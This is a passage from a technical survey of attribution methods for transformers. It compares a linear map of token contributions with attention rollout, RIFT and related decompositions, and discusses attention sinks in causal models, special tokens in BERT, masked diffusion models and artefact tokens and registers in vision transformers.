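where λₙ is the relative weight of attention in layer n. Rollout sets it to one half everywhere. Under assumptions close to those of Wu and colleagues, what happens at infinite depth depends on the sum of all the λₙ. If the sum is infinite, the first token still takes everything. If it is finite, every token keeps part of its own output.

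The sum is infinite for any constant λ, including one half, so residual connections alone don't prevent the collapse. To prevent it, attention's weight λₙ has to shrink fast enough with depth to make the sum finite. Normalising before each layer makes λₙ shrink, because the residual vector keeps growing while each new layer adds about the same amount. If the added vectors are uncorrelated and equally large, λₙ falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is still too slow to make the sum finite. But real models have a few dozen layers, so how far the shares move within those layers matters more than the limit.

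Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, for finite depth, the mask moves the shares towards the start, while residual connections and position codes that favour nearby tokens move them towards the end. Their proofs assume that, on the whole, later tokens don't attend further back than earlier ones. The averaged attention patterns they measured fit this assumption almost exactly.

They tested the theory on ten causal models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They computed λₙ from the lengths of the vectors before and after each attention layer, then predicted the average influence of each position. For models with ALiBi, the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalty and the λₙ, with no attention scores from real text. They compared the predictions with the average size of the gradient at each position. They measured error as how far influence would have to move, as a fraction of the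 text length, to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error averaged 0.62 without residual connections, only slightly less (0.60) with rollout's fixed weight of one half, and 0.09 with the measured weights.

The λₙ came from trained models, so this test can't tell whether the U shape comes from the architecture or from training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, avoids the problem by studying models before training. With random weights, queries and keys hardly match, so attention is nearly uniform, as in the three-token example. Without residual connections, the density of influence at relative position x in a long text, where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

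(ln 1/x)^(N−1) / (N − 1)!

By this formula, the first tenth of the text gets 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two and 80% with four. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. Chowdhury measured gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on 2,048 tokens, and their ranking by position matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary position codes made almost no difference. After training, the U shape remained, but with sharp spikes, many at the boundaries between documents that Chowdhury had joined together.

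*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study used a gradient-based attribution on four causal models and moved the same words through every position of a ten-word window. The preference for recent positions grew steadily with depth, while the slight preference for early ones faded. However, the method scores the vectors inside each layer, not the input tokens. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at the last position, so a score computed there must put everything on that position, wherever the information came from. Only the scores from early layers are close to input attributions. Those show a moderate preference for the end of the window and, in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, a smaller one for the beginning.

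### The best route against all routes

Averaging over thousands of texts cancels out their content and shows the effect of position. Explaining a single answer requires the effect of content instead, so rollout's dependence on position becomes a serious problem. Jin and colleagues measured it by comparing rollout with the effects of replacing individual tokens.

The paper's own method, RIFT, treats the network as an electrical circuit. Each position at each layer is a node, and the conductances between nodes come from rollout's equal mix of attention and residual connection. Resistance is one divided by conductance, so staying in place adds a resistance of between 1 and 2 per layer, while moving along an attention weight of 0.01 adds 200. RIFT finds the route from each token to the readout position with the lowest total resistance and scores the token by the inverse of that total, whereas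 rollout adds up all routes.

The test used 576 prompts and four models: three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B. In 448 prompts, the model had to look something up in an artificial list, such as the letter that goes with "river". The other 128 asked questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each prompt, Jin and colleagues picked 12 tokens, replaced each one twice with random alternatives of the same kind, and recorded how much the model's preference for the answer changed. They specified their analysis before measuring these changes.

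The rank correlation between a token's score and its effect averaged between 0.52 and 0.68 for RIFT, depending on the dataset, and did not exceed 0.37 for rollout. Rollout did worse partly because it tends to rank earlier tokens higher, while the actual effects had little to do with position. The correlation between rollout's scores and closeness to the answer ranged from −0.91 to −0.54, where −1 would mean ranking the tokens exactly from first to last. Attention flow, an older method by Abnar and Zuidema that also combines many routes, produced that exact ranking in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts.

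Rollout had matched such effects much better in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, which had no causal mask. This difference is consistent with the route counts, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and methods of replacing tokens.

RIFT's advantage may be smaller outside such tasks. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, and each answer was in one place, so one would expect a single strong route. In at least 94% of the prompts in every dataset, the best route from the token with the answer reached the readout position in one jump. In the artificial tasks, marking which tokens belonged to the relevant records would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. A summary or a judgement of tone draws on many words, so the best single route could miss most of the influence.

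### Signed blocks can cancel

T and rollout both add up all routes, but T need not rank tokens by position as rollout does. Rollout multiplies numbers that are never negative, so each extra route can only raise a token's score. In T, each step multiplies by a D-by-D matrix with positive and negative entries, so two routes can produce opposite vectors that cancel when added.

The three-token example shows how much this can matter. With the same uniform attention and two layers, but with the full residual connection that a real model has, the last row of the linear map comes from I + 2vA + v²A², where v is the value-output weight. If v = 1, the three entries are 23/18, 17/18 and 32/18, in the same proportions as rollout's shares. If v = −1, each layer subtracts the average it collects, and the entries are −1/18, −7/18 and 8/18. Routes with one attention step now have the opposite sign to those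 with two, so they partly cancel. The first token has the most routes, but its entry is close to zero, and the middle token's is seven times as large in magnitude. Rollout gives the same answer in both cases because it doesn't include v.

Cancellation doesn't guarantee that T is free of position bias. If routes had equal strength and random signs, their sum would typically grow with the square root of their number, so the sum over 3 × 10²⁷ routes would still be far larger than the sum over 28. The bias in a trained model depends on which routes it uses and how their matrices align, and route counts don't measure either.

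Jin and colleagues did not test T. Their closest test used the sensitivity of each token's vector to each other token's vector as the conductance in the two 1.7B models. Effective resistance, a score that lets current spread over all routes, still ranked the tokens almost exactly by position. But sensitivity here is the size of a matrix, so the signs are lost before the routes combine. The norm score of TensorLens takes the size only after adding all the routes, so opposite routes can still cancel. Jin and colleagues also tested the ordinary gradient times the input, which reached a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 on the artificial tasks. This doesn't test T either, because the ordinary gradient includes changes in the attention weights.

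### The first token as an attention sink

In trained causal models, the first token also receives a large part of the attention directly, even if it means nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) summarises the usual explanation. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must still attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token suits this purpose because every later token can attend to it. It also takes in nothing from other tokens, and models learn to give it a small value vector, so attending to it changes little.

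The mask thus favours the first token in two ways. That token has the most routes to the output, and trained heads use it as a sink. Wu and colleagues connect the two by citing earlier experiments in which the position of the sinks depended on the mask. With a sliding window, the sink was still the first token of the whole text, not the first in each window. With a prefix mask, all the prefix tokens became sinks. *BOS Summary* (2026) reports that in models that take both images and text, sinks also form on image patches that carry little information.

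How much a sink contributes depends on its value vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured this with a score that amounts to the input-output projection of TensorLens for a single attention layer, divided by its total so that the shares add up to one. The share of token j in one head is

attention weight × (length of its value vector / length of the output) × cosine of the angle between them

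where the value vector has already gone through the output matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but made only 14% of the contribution. In a 1B Llama model, the figures were 63% and 24%. (The paper prints identical figures for the 3B and 8B models, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.) T includes the value and output matrices, so it applies this discount automatically. Rollout treats the full 71% as influence.

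The discount comes from the length and direction of the first token's value vector. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that this vector is roughly 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The vector also points slightly away from the value vectors of other tokens, with a median cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2. But the discount is not universal. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output.

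Because the sink's value vector opposes those of the other tokens, a head can bring its output to zero without giving the sink all of its attention. Suppose the other tokens' values average 1 along some direction and the sink's value is −0.2. If the sink gets a share a of the attention, the head's output is (1 − a) − 0.2a, which is zero at a = 0.83. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the output was shortest when the sink's attention weight was well below 1. As they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions became steadily worse. A contribution can therefore be small in T and still matter for the model's predictions.

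Many causal models start every text with the same marker token. Since this token can attend only to itself, its vectors are the same in every text, at every layer. Each head that attends to it adds a fixed vector, scaled by the attention weight. This acts much like a bias with adjustable strength, and *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the attention sink's effect as a shared bias in models that also process sound and video. T assigns this contribution to the first token because it enters through a token rather than a learned constant. When the text begins with a marker, one can set this share aside along with the bias term. Without a marker, an ordinary word comes first, and its score mixes the contribution of its meaning with what the model would have added for any first word.

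T treats the attention weights as fixed, so it also omits the sink's effect on the other weights. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the sink, whose value is nearly zero, and 0.2 on a word with a value of 1. The output is 0.2, which T attributes to the word, giving the sink a score near zero. If we removed the sink from the input, the softmax would give the word a weight of 1, and the output would be five times as large.

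This makes removal tests on causal models sensitive to how they treat the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens by setting their value vectors to zero, so the attention weights changed only in later layers. In their main test, on four causal models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they never removed sinks, and their score identified important tokens better than attention weights did. When they allowed sinks to be removed, ranking by attention removed the sinks first and the models broke down at once. A test that rewards the largest change would count that breakdown as a success for attention weights, even though the removed token carried no information about the text.

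## Masked language models: context from both sides and special tokens

In BERT and other masked models, every token can attend to every other, so any block of T can be non-zero. A text of 128 tokens can have 16,384 non-zero blocks, compared with 8,256 under a causal mask.

Changing any one word can also change every block, so an attribution for BERT applies only to that exact input, including the position of every [MASK].

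This matters when a text has several blanks. Given "the [MASK] to the cabinets [MASK] rusty", BERT can fill both in one pass, and two rows of the same map explain the two predictions. But it predicts the words separately, so it may combine "keys" with "is". To avoid this, one can insert the word predicted for the first blank and run the model again for the second, which takes one pass and one map per blank. If the first word is "key", the second map treats it like any other input word and does not trace it back to whatever made the model choose it.

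### One sentence read out in two ways

In their tests on verb agreement, Arras and colleagues attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. BERT received the words on both sides of the blank, and its input averaged 30 tokens. GPT-2 received only the words before the verb, which averaged 11 tokens.

Consider "the key to the cabinets [MASK] rusty", where the final vector at [MASK] gives the logits of "is" and "are". Suppose somebody has also fine-tuned a copy of BERT to tell complaints from praise, and gives it the full sentence, "the key to the cabinets is rusty". Here the classifier uses the final vector at [CLS]. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

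| Input token | Read out at [MASK]: "is" minus "are" | Read out at [CLS]: "complaint" minus "praise" |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "key" | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| "cabinets" | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| "the", "to", "the" | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| [MASK] or "is" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "rusty" | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| [SEP] | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bias term | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The [MASK] placeholder gets 0.8 in the first column, although it doesn't identify any word. This score depends partly on context, so it isn't simply the model's default preference when it has to guess without context. Suppose a ReLU neuron at the [MASK] position receives 2 from the [MASK] embedding, 4 from "key" and −3 from a bias. Its output is 3, to which [MASK] contributes 2. Without "key", the neuron would receive −1 and output zero. [MASK]'s contribution of 2 therefore depends on "key", but the decomposition attributes it entirely to [MASK].

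This also means we can't set [MASK]'s share aside with the bias term, as we can for a start marker in a causal model. The vectors at [MASK] start from the same embedding in every input but change with the surrounding words. Explaining the difference between two logits helps a little, because it cancels whatever [MASK] adds equally to both verbs.

If one instead leaves "is" unmasked and reads out its position, most of the credit will probably go to "is" itself. BERT is also trained to predict some unmasked words, and it can do so by copying them. To find out which other words support "is", one has to mask it.

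The [CLS] token gets 0.9 in the second column. Its embedding is also the same in every input. Its contribution depends on fine-tuning, which changes both the classifier and the weights inside the blocks. If somebody fine-tuned BERT to sort texts by topic instead, the same sentence would have a different T, and "cabinets" might get the highest score.

### How the decomposition grew up on BERT

Researchers worked out much of the decomposition on BERT, adding one component at a time. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) started with the value and output matrices. For each head, it multiplies a token's vector, after both matrices have been applied, by the token's attention weight and uses the length of the result as the token's contribution.

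This helped to explain a puzzle about [SEP], the token that separates sentences. Kevin Clark and co-workers had found in 2019 that [SEP] receives very large attention weights in BERT, but that changing these weights does not affect the predictions. They suggested that heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues tested BERT-Base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that large weights on [SEP] tend to go with short vectors. These are the rank correlations between attention weight and vector length:

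| Token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

[SEP] therefore contributes little despite its large attention weights, as does the first token in causal models. Common words also have shorter vectors than rare words, but their attention weights do not follow this pattern.

Unlike the first token of a causal model, [SEP] can attend to the whole text. In later blocks, attention to the [SEP] position may therefore carry information from ordinary words. A single-layer measure would attribute this information to [SEP], whereas T traces it back to the words.

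#### Residual connections and normalisation

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) analyses attention together with the residual connection around it and the normalisation that follows. It measures how much of a token's updated vector comes from other tokens. For BERT-Base, the estimate is 97% from attention weights alone and 49% from attention rollout, which gives the residual connection a weight of one half. Measured with the actual vectors, the share is only 19%.

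The gap widens with depth. If a token kept 81% of itself in each of 12 blocks, and the shares multiplied, about 8% would remain at the end. Keeping half each time would leave 0.02%. Vector lengths don't multiply this simply, and the calculation ignores the feed-forward layers, but rollout clearly exaggerates the mixing in BERT.

[MASK] takes in more from its context than other tokens do. In the middle and later layers, its share from other tokens was 19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall. This fits the training task, in which the model can reproduce most words from their own embeddings but has to infer the masked ones from context.

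*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) includes the second residual connection and normalisation of each block but leaves out the feed-forward layer's own contribution. It combines the layers by multiplication, as rollout does. The paper compares the resulting scores at [CLS] with gradient-based ones, using a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews. The rank correlation was 0.73 with the first residual connection but no normalisation, −0.21 with only the first normalisation added, and 0.77 with both normalisations.

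The likely reason is that both normalisations have extreme learned scales in some channels, and these scales counteract each other. Including more of the model can therefore make an attribution worse if the new component's effect depends on one that is still missing. The test measures agreement with gradients, not faithfulness. In their examples, [CLS] drew mostly on itself in the first few layers, and the attribution shifted to words such as "meaningful" and "waste" only in deeper layers.

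#### Feed-forward layers

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, added the feed-forward layer to the analysis. To handle the activation function, they used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies this average by the difference between the two inputs. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the outputs for those inputs.

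Suppose token j supplies zⱼ of a neuron's input z. With a baseline of zero and an activation function φ that is zero at zero, its share of the output is

zⱼ · ∫₀¹ φ′(αz) dα = zⱼ · φ(z)/z

TensorLens gets exactly this by freezing the ratio φ(z)/z. Atad and colleagues chose the ratio for its simplicity, but this derivation justifies it better by showing that it is the average slope of the activation function between zero and the actual input. This still depends on choosing zero as the baseline.

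Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to single layers of 11 masked models and two small causal ones. They measured how much each component changed the ranking of contributions, using one minus the rank correlation between contributions before and after it. The change from feed-forward layers averaged 0.21 in BERT-Base and 0.15 in GPT-2, and was largest in layers 3 and 9–11 of BERT and in early layers of GPT-2. The two models also differ in where they normalise, so the causal mask may not explain the difference. In both kinds of model, the surrounding residual connections and normalisation partly cancelled the effect of the feed-forward layer.

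#### From single layers to the whole model

The 2020 to 2023 studies by Kobayashi and colleagues covered one layer at a time, and GlobEnc reduced each contribution to its length before combining layers. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) instead kept a separate vector for each input token and passed all of them through every layer of BERT, using the ratio φ(z)/z at the activation functions.

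They also continued the decomposition through the classifier. BERT's classifier has two layers with an activation function between them, so its output is not a fixed set of weights times the [CLS] vector. Freezing one more list of ratios makes the relationship linear and gives each token a positive or negative score for each class. In one example, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Methods that ignored the classifier highlighted the words "or bolted", which counted towards a different answer.

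These are the same contributions that T gives for BERT, except for the biases. TensorLens adds the map itself and extends the approach to causal models and vision transformers. The paper compares its scores with those of GlobEnc but not with those of DecompX.

DecompX divides each bias among the tokens, whereas T keeps biases in a separate term. A token's share of a bias is proportional to the absolute value of the dot product between the bias and the token's contribution. For example, if the bias is (2, 0) and the contributions are (3, 1) and (−1, 4), the dot products are 6 and −2. The first token gets three quarters of the bias and the second gets one quarter, even though the second token's contribution points away from the bias. The final scores add up to the full logit only because this convention divides the biases among the tokens.

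According to Modarressi and colleagues, leaving out the biases hardly affected their removal tests but gave [SEP] too much weight. These tests could not have detected a problem with [SEP], because they never removed special tokens. The scores of [CLS] and [SEP] in BERT are therefore supported only by the algebra, and no test has checked whether they reflect anything the model relies on.

### Local and global attention in ModernBERT

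ModernBERT limits attention in most of its layers to save computation on long texts. Every third layer has global attention, in which each token can attend to the whole text. In the other layers, a token can attend to at most 64 tokens on either side.

In a local layer, the attention operator is zero wherever two tokens are more than 64 positions apart. A single global layer can make every block of T non-zero. However, a word 2,000 tokens into the text can affect [CLS] only through a global layer, while words near [CLS] have many more routes to it.

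Local attention also limits the use of special tokens as sinks. In the middle of a long text, [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end are out of range, so heads in the local layers would need other tokens as sinks, perhaps punctuation.

Atad and colleagues tested ModernBERT on texts of 128 tokens. At that length, a local layer excludes about 25% of token pairs, compared with 98% at 8,192 tokens, ModernBERT's maximum input length. We can therefore learn little from their results about attributions for long documents.

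### Models that write by unmasking

Masked diffusion language models, such as LLaDA and Dream, generate text by predicting masked tokens. They start with a prompt followed by a row of [MASK] tokens. At each step, the model predicts all the masked tokens, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked for the next step.

T covers a single step, so each step needs a new map. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which tracked internal features throughout generation, used 64 steps for LLaDA, 256 for Dream and 1,024 for the older models MDLM and SEDD. A causal model also takes its own words as input, but one map of the finished text has a row for every prediction it made.

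The maps for successive steps cannot simply be multiplied together, because no linear relationship connects the logits of one step to the input of the next. Take the text "The capital of France is [MASK], on the river [MASK]". Suppose the model fills in "Paris" first and "Seine" in the next step, and the second map assigns 4 of the logit of "Seine" to "Paris" and 1 to "France". "France" was also the main reason for choosing "Paris", so we could give it a proportional share of the 4, but this would be a convention that doesn't follow from the model's arithmetic. The model looks up the same embedding for "Paris" whether its logit was slightly or far above the others. T also doesn't explain the choice of which blank to fill first.

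Three studies from 2026 have applied integrated gradients to such models instead of using a frozen forward pass. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes scores at each step, based on how strongly the model favours its own completion. The scores add up to the difference the prompt makes at that step when the words already filled in are held constant. Once "Paris" is in place, removing "France" from the prompt may make little difference to "Seine", so "France" would get a low score. The method can show how each prompt word's direct influence changes over time, but it doesn't add up the influence that passes through earlier choices.

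*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the [MASK] embedding as the baseline. It argues that diffusion models learn to treat [MASK] as an absence of information, whereas causal models have no equivalent. This is a good reason to prefer [MASK] to a zero vector. The paper's claim that the path from [MASK] to the actual word consists of states encountered during training is less convincing, because ordinary masked training includes both ends of the path but not the mixtures in between.

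The same baseline can be used with T. If m is the vector that [MASK] would have at position j, then

Tᵢⱼ xⱼ = Tᵢⱼ m + Tᵢⱼ (xⱼ − m)

The last term is the difference between the word's contribution and the contribution [MASK] would make in its place, with everything else held fixed. For a token that is already [MASK], this term is zero. In the example with the key and the cabinets, the placeholder's 0.8 would move into a constant, and only real words and the other special tokens would have their own scores.

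*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the internal connections of causal and diffusion models. It scores each connection by its effect on the difference between two versions of an input. For diffusion models, both versions have masks in the same places and follow the same unmasking schedule, so only the visible words differ. Comparisons based on T need the same precaution, because an extra [MASK] would change the map even if the visible words stayed the same.

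## Vision transformers: patches, pixels and artefact tokens

For a vision transformer with readout from [CLS], T has the same form as for a BERT classifier. But a patch's embedding is a linear function of its colour values, so the decomposition can continue past the patches to the pixels.

### From patches to pixels

Let vⱼ be the colour values of patch j, stacked in a column. Let E be the patch embedding matrix, b_E its bias and pⱼ the position vector. The vector that enters the first block is xⱼ = E vⱼ + b_E + pⱼ, so the contribution of the patch is

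Tᵢⱼ xⱼ = Tᵢⱼ E vⱼ + Tᵢⱼ (b_E + pⱼ)

The product Tᵢⱼ E vⱼ is a sum with one term per colour value. The remainder comes from the position vector and the embedding bias, so it cannot be attributed to any pixel. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 150,528 colour values. A single backward pass through the frozen model gives a class score for each value.

A patch can have a small score even when its pixels have large ones, because the pixel scores can cancel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 3 and −3 on a logit, as they might if the model detects an edge. They contribute 2.7 and −2.4. If the position vector and bias add 0.2, the patch scores only 0.5.

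Words have no finer level corresponding to pixels. One can also write the embedding lookup as a matrix product, by multiplying the embedding table by a column with a one at the word's entry and zeros elsewhere. But the zeros contribute nothing, so the word's entry gets the whole contribution.

Pixel scores also depend on which colour counts as zero. Image models usually subtract an average colour from every pixel before the patch embedding, so a pixel of that colour contributes nothing. If one instead used the original values and moved the subtracted constant into the remainder, black pixels would contribute nothing. Both versions are exact and give each patch the same total, but their heat maps of a black bird against a grey sky would look very different.

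Another problem is noisy gradients, which *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes as a known weakness of ViTs. The paper traces how features inside a model influence one another, and corrects the gradients by removing or rescaling some backward routes. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, this raised the faithfulness of the traced connections from 52% to 82%. Freezing the attention weights and standard deviations also removes backward routes, so the frozen gradient may be less noisy than the ordinary one. However, the study averaged its features over all patches, so its results provide little evidence about pixel maps.

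### Three kinds of output

With readout from [CLS], a patch can reach the output only through attention, because the residual connections at [CLS] carry the [CLS] token's own embedding. Other models average the final vectors of all N patches. The contribution of patch j is then

(1/N) Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ

and every patch also has a direct route to the output, through the residual connections at its own position. A segmentation model, which labels each patch or pixel, has a separate output for every patch. Each label needs its own row of T, so an image with 196 patches has 196 heat maps. To explain a whole region, one can add up the logits of its patches and run one backward pass.

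A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an image has two patches, bird and sky, each with a value of 1, and a [CLS] token with a value of 0. The model has one attention layer, which copies values, and a residual connection. [CLS] puts 0.8 of its attention on the bird and 0.2 on the sky. The bird patch attends only to itself, and the sky patch attends only to the bird. The contributions are:

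| Output | From the bird | From the sky |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two patches | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sky patch alone | 1 | 1 |

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the [CLS] vector concatenated with the average patch vector. The class score of a patch is then the sum of its scores for the two halves. They also studied Swin and PVT, which have no [CLS] token and average their patches. Swin merges neighbouring patches between stages. This step is linear, so T still exists, but it has fewer output tokens than input tokens.

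### Background positions that describe the object

In the two-patch example, half of the final vector at the sky position comes from the bird patch. If [CLS] attended only to that position in a second layer, that layer's attention map would highlight only the sky. T would attribute the vector equally to sky and bird, because it traces the vector back to the input.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found this kind of mixing in a standard ViT trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The patch whose final vector was most similar to that of [CLS] lay inside the box around the labelled object in only 43% of images, compared with 68% for a convolutional network. Blanking out the half of the patches most similar to [CLS] did not lower accuracy, but blanking out the 70% least similar lowered it by up to 60%.

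The background positions resembled the image's overall description, but the model didn't depend on the pixels there. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model spreads information about the object into the background, because the label applies to the whole image and attention can reach every patch. To test this, they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller ViT. The share of images where the patch most similar to the overall description fell inside the box rose from 50% to 60%, but accuracy dropped from 72% to 64%.

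#### High-norm patches and registers

In some models, a few background positions also develop very long vectors. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) first described these artefact tokens in detail, using DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels. In the largest version of DINOv2, about 2% of patches had final vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches looked much like their neighbours, as patches of plain sky do. The long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training was complete.

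To find out what the vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final vector of a single patch. These are the accuracies:

| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

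High-norm patches therefore lose information about their own part of the image and gain information about the whole image, although the gain on ImageNet is small. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model reuses uninformative patches as working memory. Like the first token of a causal model, these patches receive much of the attention, but their location varies between images.

To remove the long patch vectors, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and whose final vectors the model discards. The long vectors disappeared. With registers, a method that finds objects from DINOv2's patch vectors located them correctly in 55% of images in one dataset, up from 35%. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the result fell slightly, from 39% to 37%. Registers didn't correct the mixing that Shi and colleagues measured. In their standard ViT, the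 share of images in which the most similar patch lay on the object fell from 42.7% to 41.5%.

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated much of this work and found that high norms and bright spots in attention maps don't always coincide. In DINOv2-Large, some patches received disproportionate attention but did not have unusually high norms. High norms also occurred in small models such as DeiT3-Small, so model size alone does not explain them.

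#### Registers without retraining

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors to a few neurons. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, the vectors appear after the feed-forward layer of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are strongly active at the affected patches. They added one extra token, initialised to zeros, to the trained model. For each responsible neuron, they copied its highest activation to the new token and set its activation to zero everywhere else.

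The long vector moved to the new token, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so accuracy depends on having the long vectors somewhere, though they don't have to be on a patch.

The attention maps became visibly cleaner, but not always more accurate. When Jiang and colleagues turned the last layer's [CLS] attention into object outlines, the overlap with the true outlines rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, although the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. For DINOv2, the overlap barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.9%, and the version with trained registers reached only 33.9%.

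### What artefact tokens do to T

Nobody appears to have measured how artefact tokens affect full linear contributions. Atad and colleagues do not discuss them. Jiang and colleagues made the closest measurement. In DINOv2's last attention layer, they separated what registers add to other tokens from what the remaining tokens add. Using five of their untrained registers instead of one hardly changed the direction of the update (cosine similarity 0.985). This fits the idea that registers act like a bias, but the measurement covers only one layer and doesn't give the registers' share of the final output.

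According to Jiang and colleagues, Darcet's team suggested that OpenCLIP's value matrices map the long vectors to nearly zero. If so, the patches with those vectors would contribute little through attention in T, even if they are bright in an attention map, because T includes the value matrices.

A long vector should also suppress the patch's own content. Suppose the content has a standard deviation of 1 and a feed-forward layer adds an unrelated vector with a standard deviation of 10. The next normalisation divides the sum by about 10, so the following layer receives the content at about a tenth of its original size. T captures this loss because its normalisation factors come from the actual run.

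An experiment with misleading text shows that the loss is real. CLIP can misclassify an object when the name of a different object is written on it, and did so in 50.5% of the images that Jiang and colleagues tested. When they moved the long vectors onto the patches containing the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text.

But T may still credit a plain patch for something other than its content. If uniform sky activates the responsible neurons, the ratio rule assigns most of the vector they add to the sky patch. That vector may be nearly the same in every image, so the patch's score would reflect a constant in the model rather than the sky.

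Registers move this credit elsewhere. A trained register has a learned input vector and gets its own contribution, which we can report separately from those of the patches. The register of Jiang and colleagues starts as a vector of zeros, so its contribution Tᵢⱼ xⱼ is exactly zero. Its influence goes into the bias term if we treat the copied activations as constants, or to the patches they came from if we trace them back. Both choices reproduce the edited model's output.

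In models that average their patches, it also matters whether the final normalisation comes before or after the averaging. If 2% of the vectors are ten times as long as the rest, they make up about 17% of the total length. Averaging first therefore gives these few positions a large weight, whereas normalising each patch first gives them about the same length as the others.

### Splitting CLIP's image vector

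CLIP consists of an image model and a text model that produce vectors in the same space, so one can compare any part of an image vector with a sentence. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to describe the parts in words. Leaving normalisation aside, they wrote the contribution of position j through head h of layer l as

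P · aˡʰⱼ · Wˡʰ_O Wˡʰ_V zˡⱼ

where aˡʰⱼ is the attention that [CLS] pays to position j, zˡⱼ is the vector there when it enters the layer, and P is the matrix that maps the ViT's output into the shared space. Adding these terms over positions gives one vector per head, and adding them over layers and heads gives one vector per position.

To describe a head, the algorithm starts with about 3,500 sentences. It picks the sentence whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction and repeats. Some heads had a clear theme. The top descriptions for one head in the large model were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads tracked colours, numbers of objects or places, but many had no single theme.

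The descriptions retained most of what the classifier uses. When each head in the last four layers was represented by 60 sentences and everything else was replaced by its average, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the intact model. The descriptions were also useful for editing the model. On pictures of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, switching off the heads that track location raised accuracy on the hardest group from 48% to 73%.

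These contributions differ from those of T because zˡⱼ already contains information that earlier layers mixed in from other positions. A high score for a background position may therefore reflect the object. T would trace zˡⱼ back to the input patches and include the feed-forward layers. Gandelsman and colleagues studied only direct effects on the output, not influence that passes through later layers.

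Even so, their heat maps matched the outlines of objects better than those of several older methods, with an average overlap of 54.5%, compared with 40.6% for attention rollout. It probably helped that they subtracted the average heat map over all ImageNet classes, which cancels any contribution that favours every class equally. The same subtraction would work for T's class scores and might remove much of the constant effect of artefact tokens. But overlap with an object is not evidence of faithfulness, because a model may use the background.

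#### Beyond CLIP

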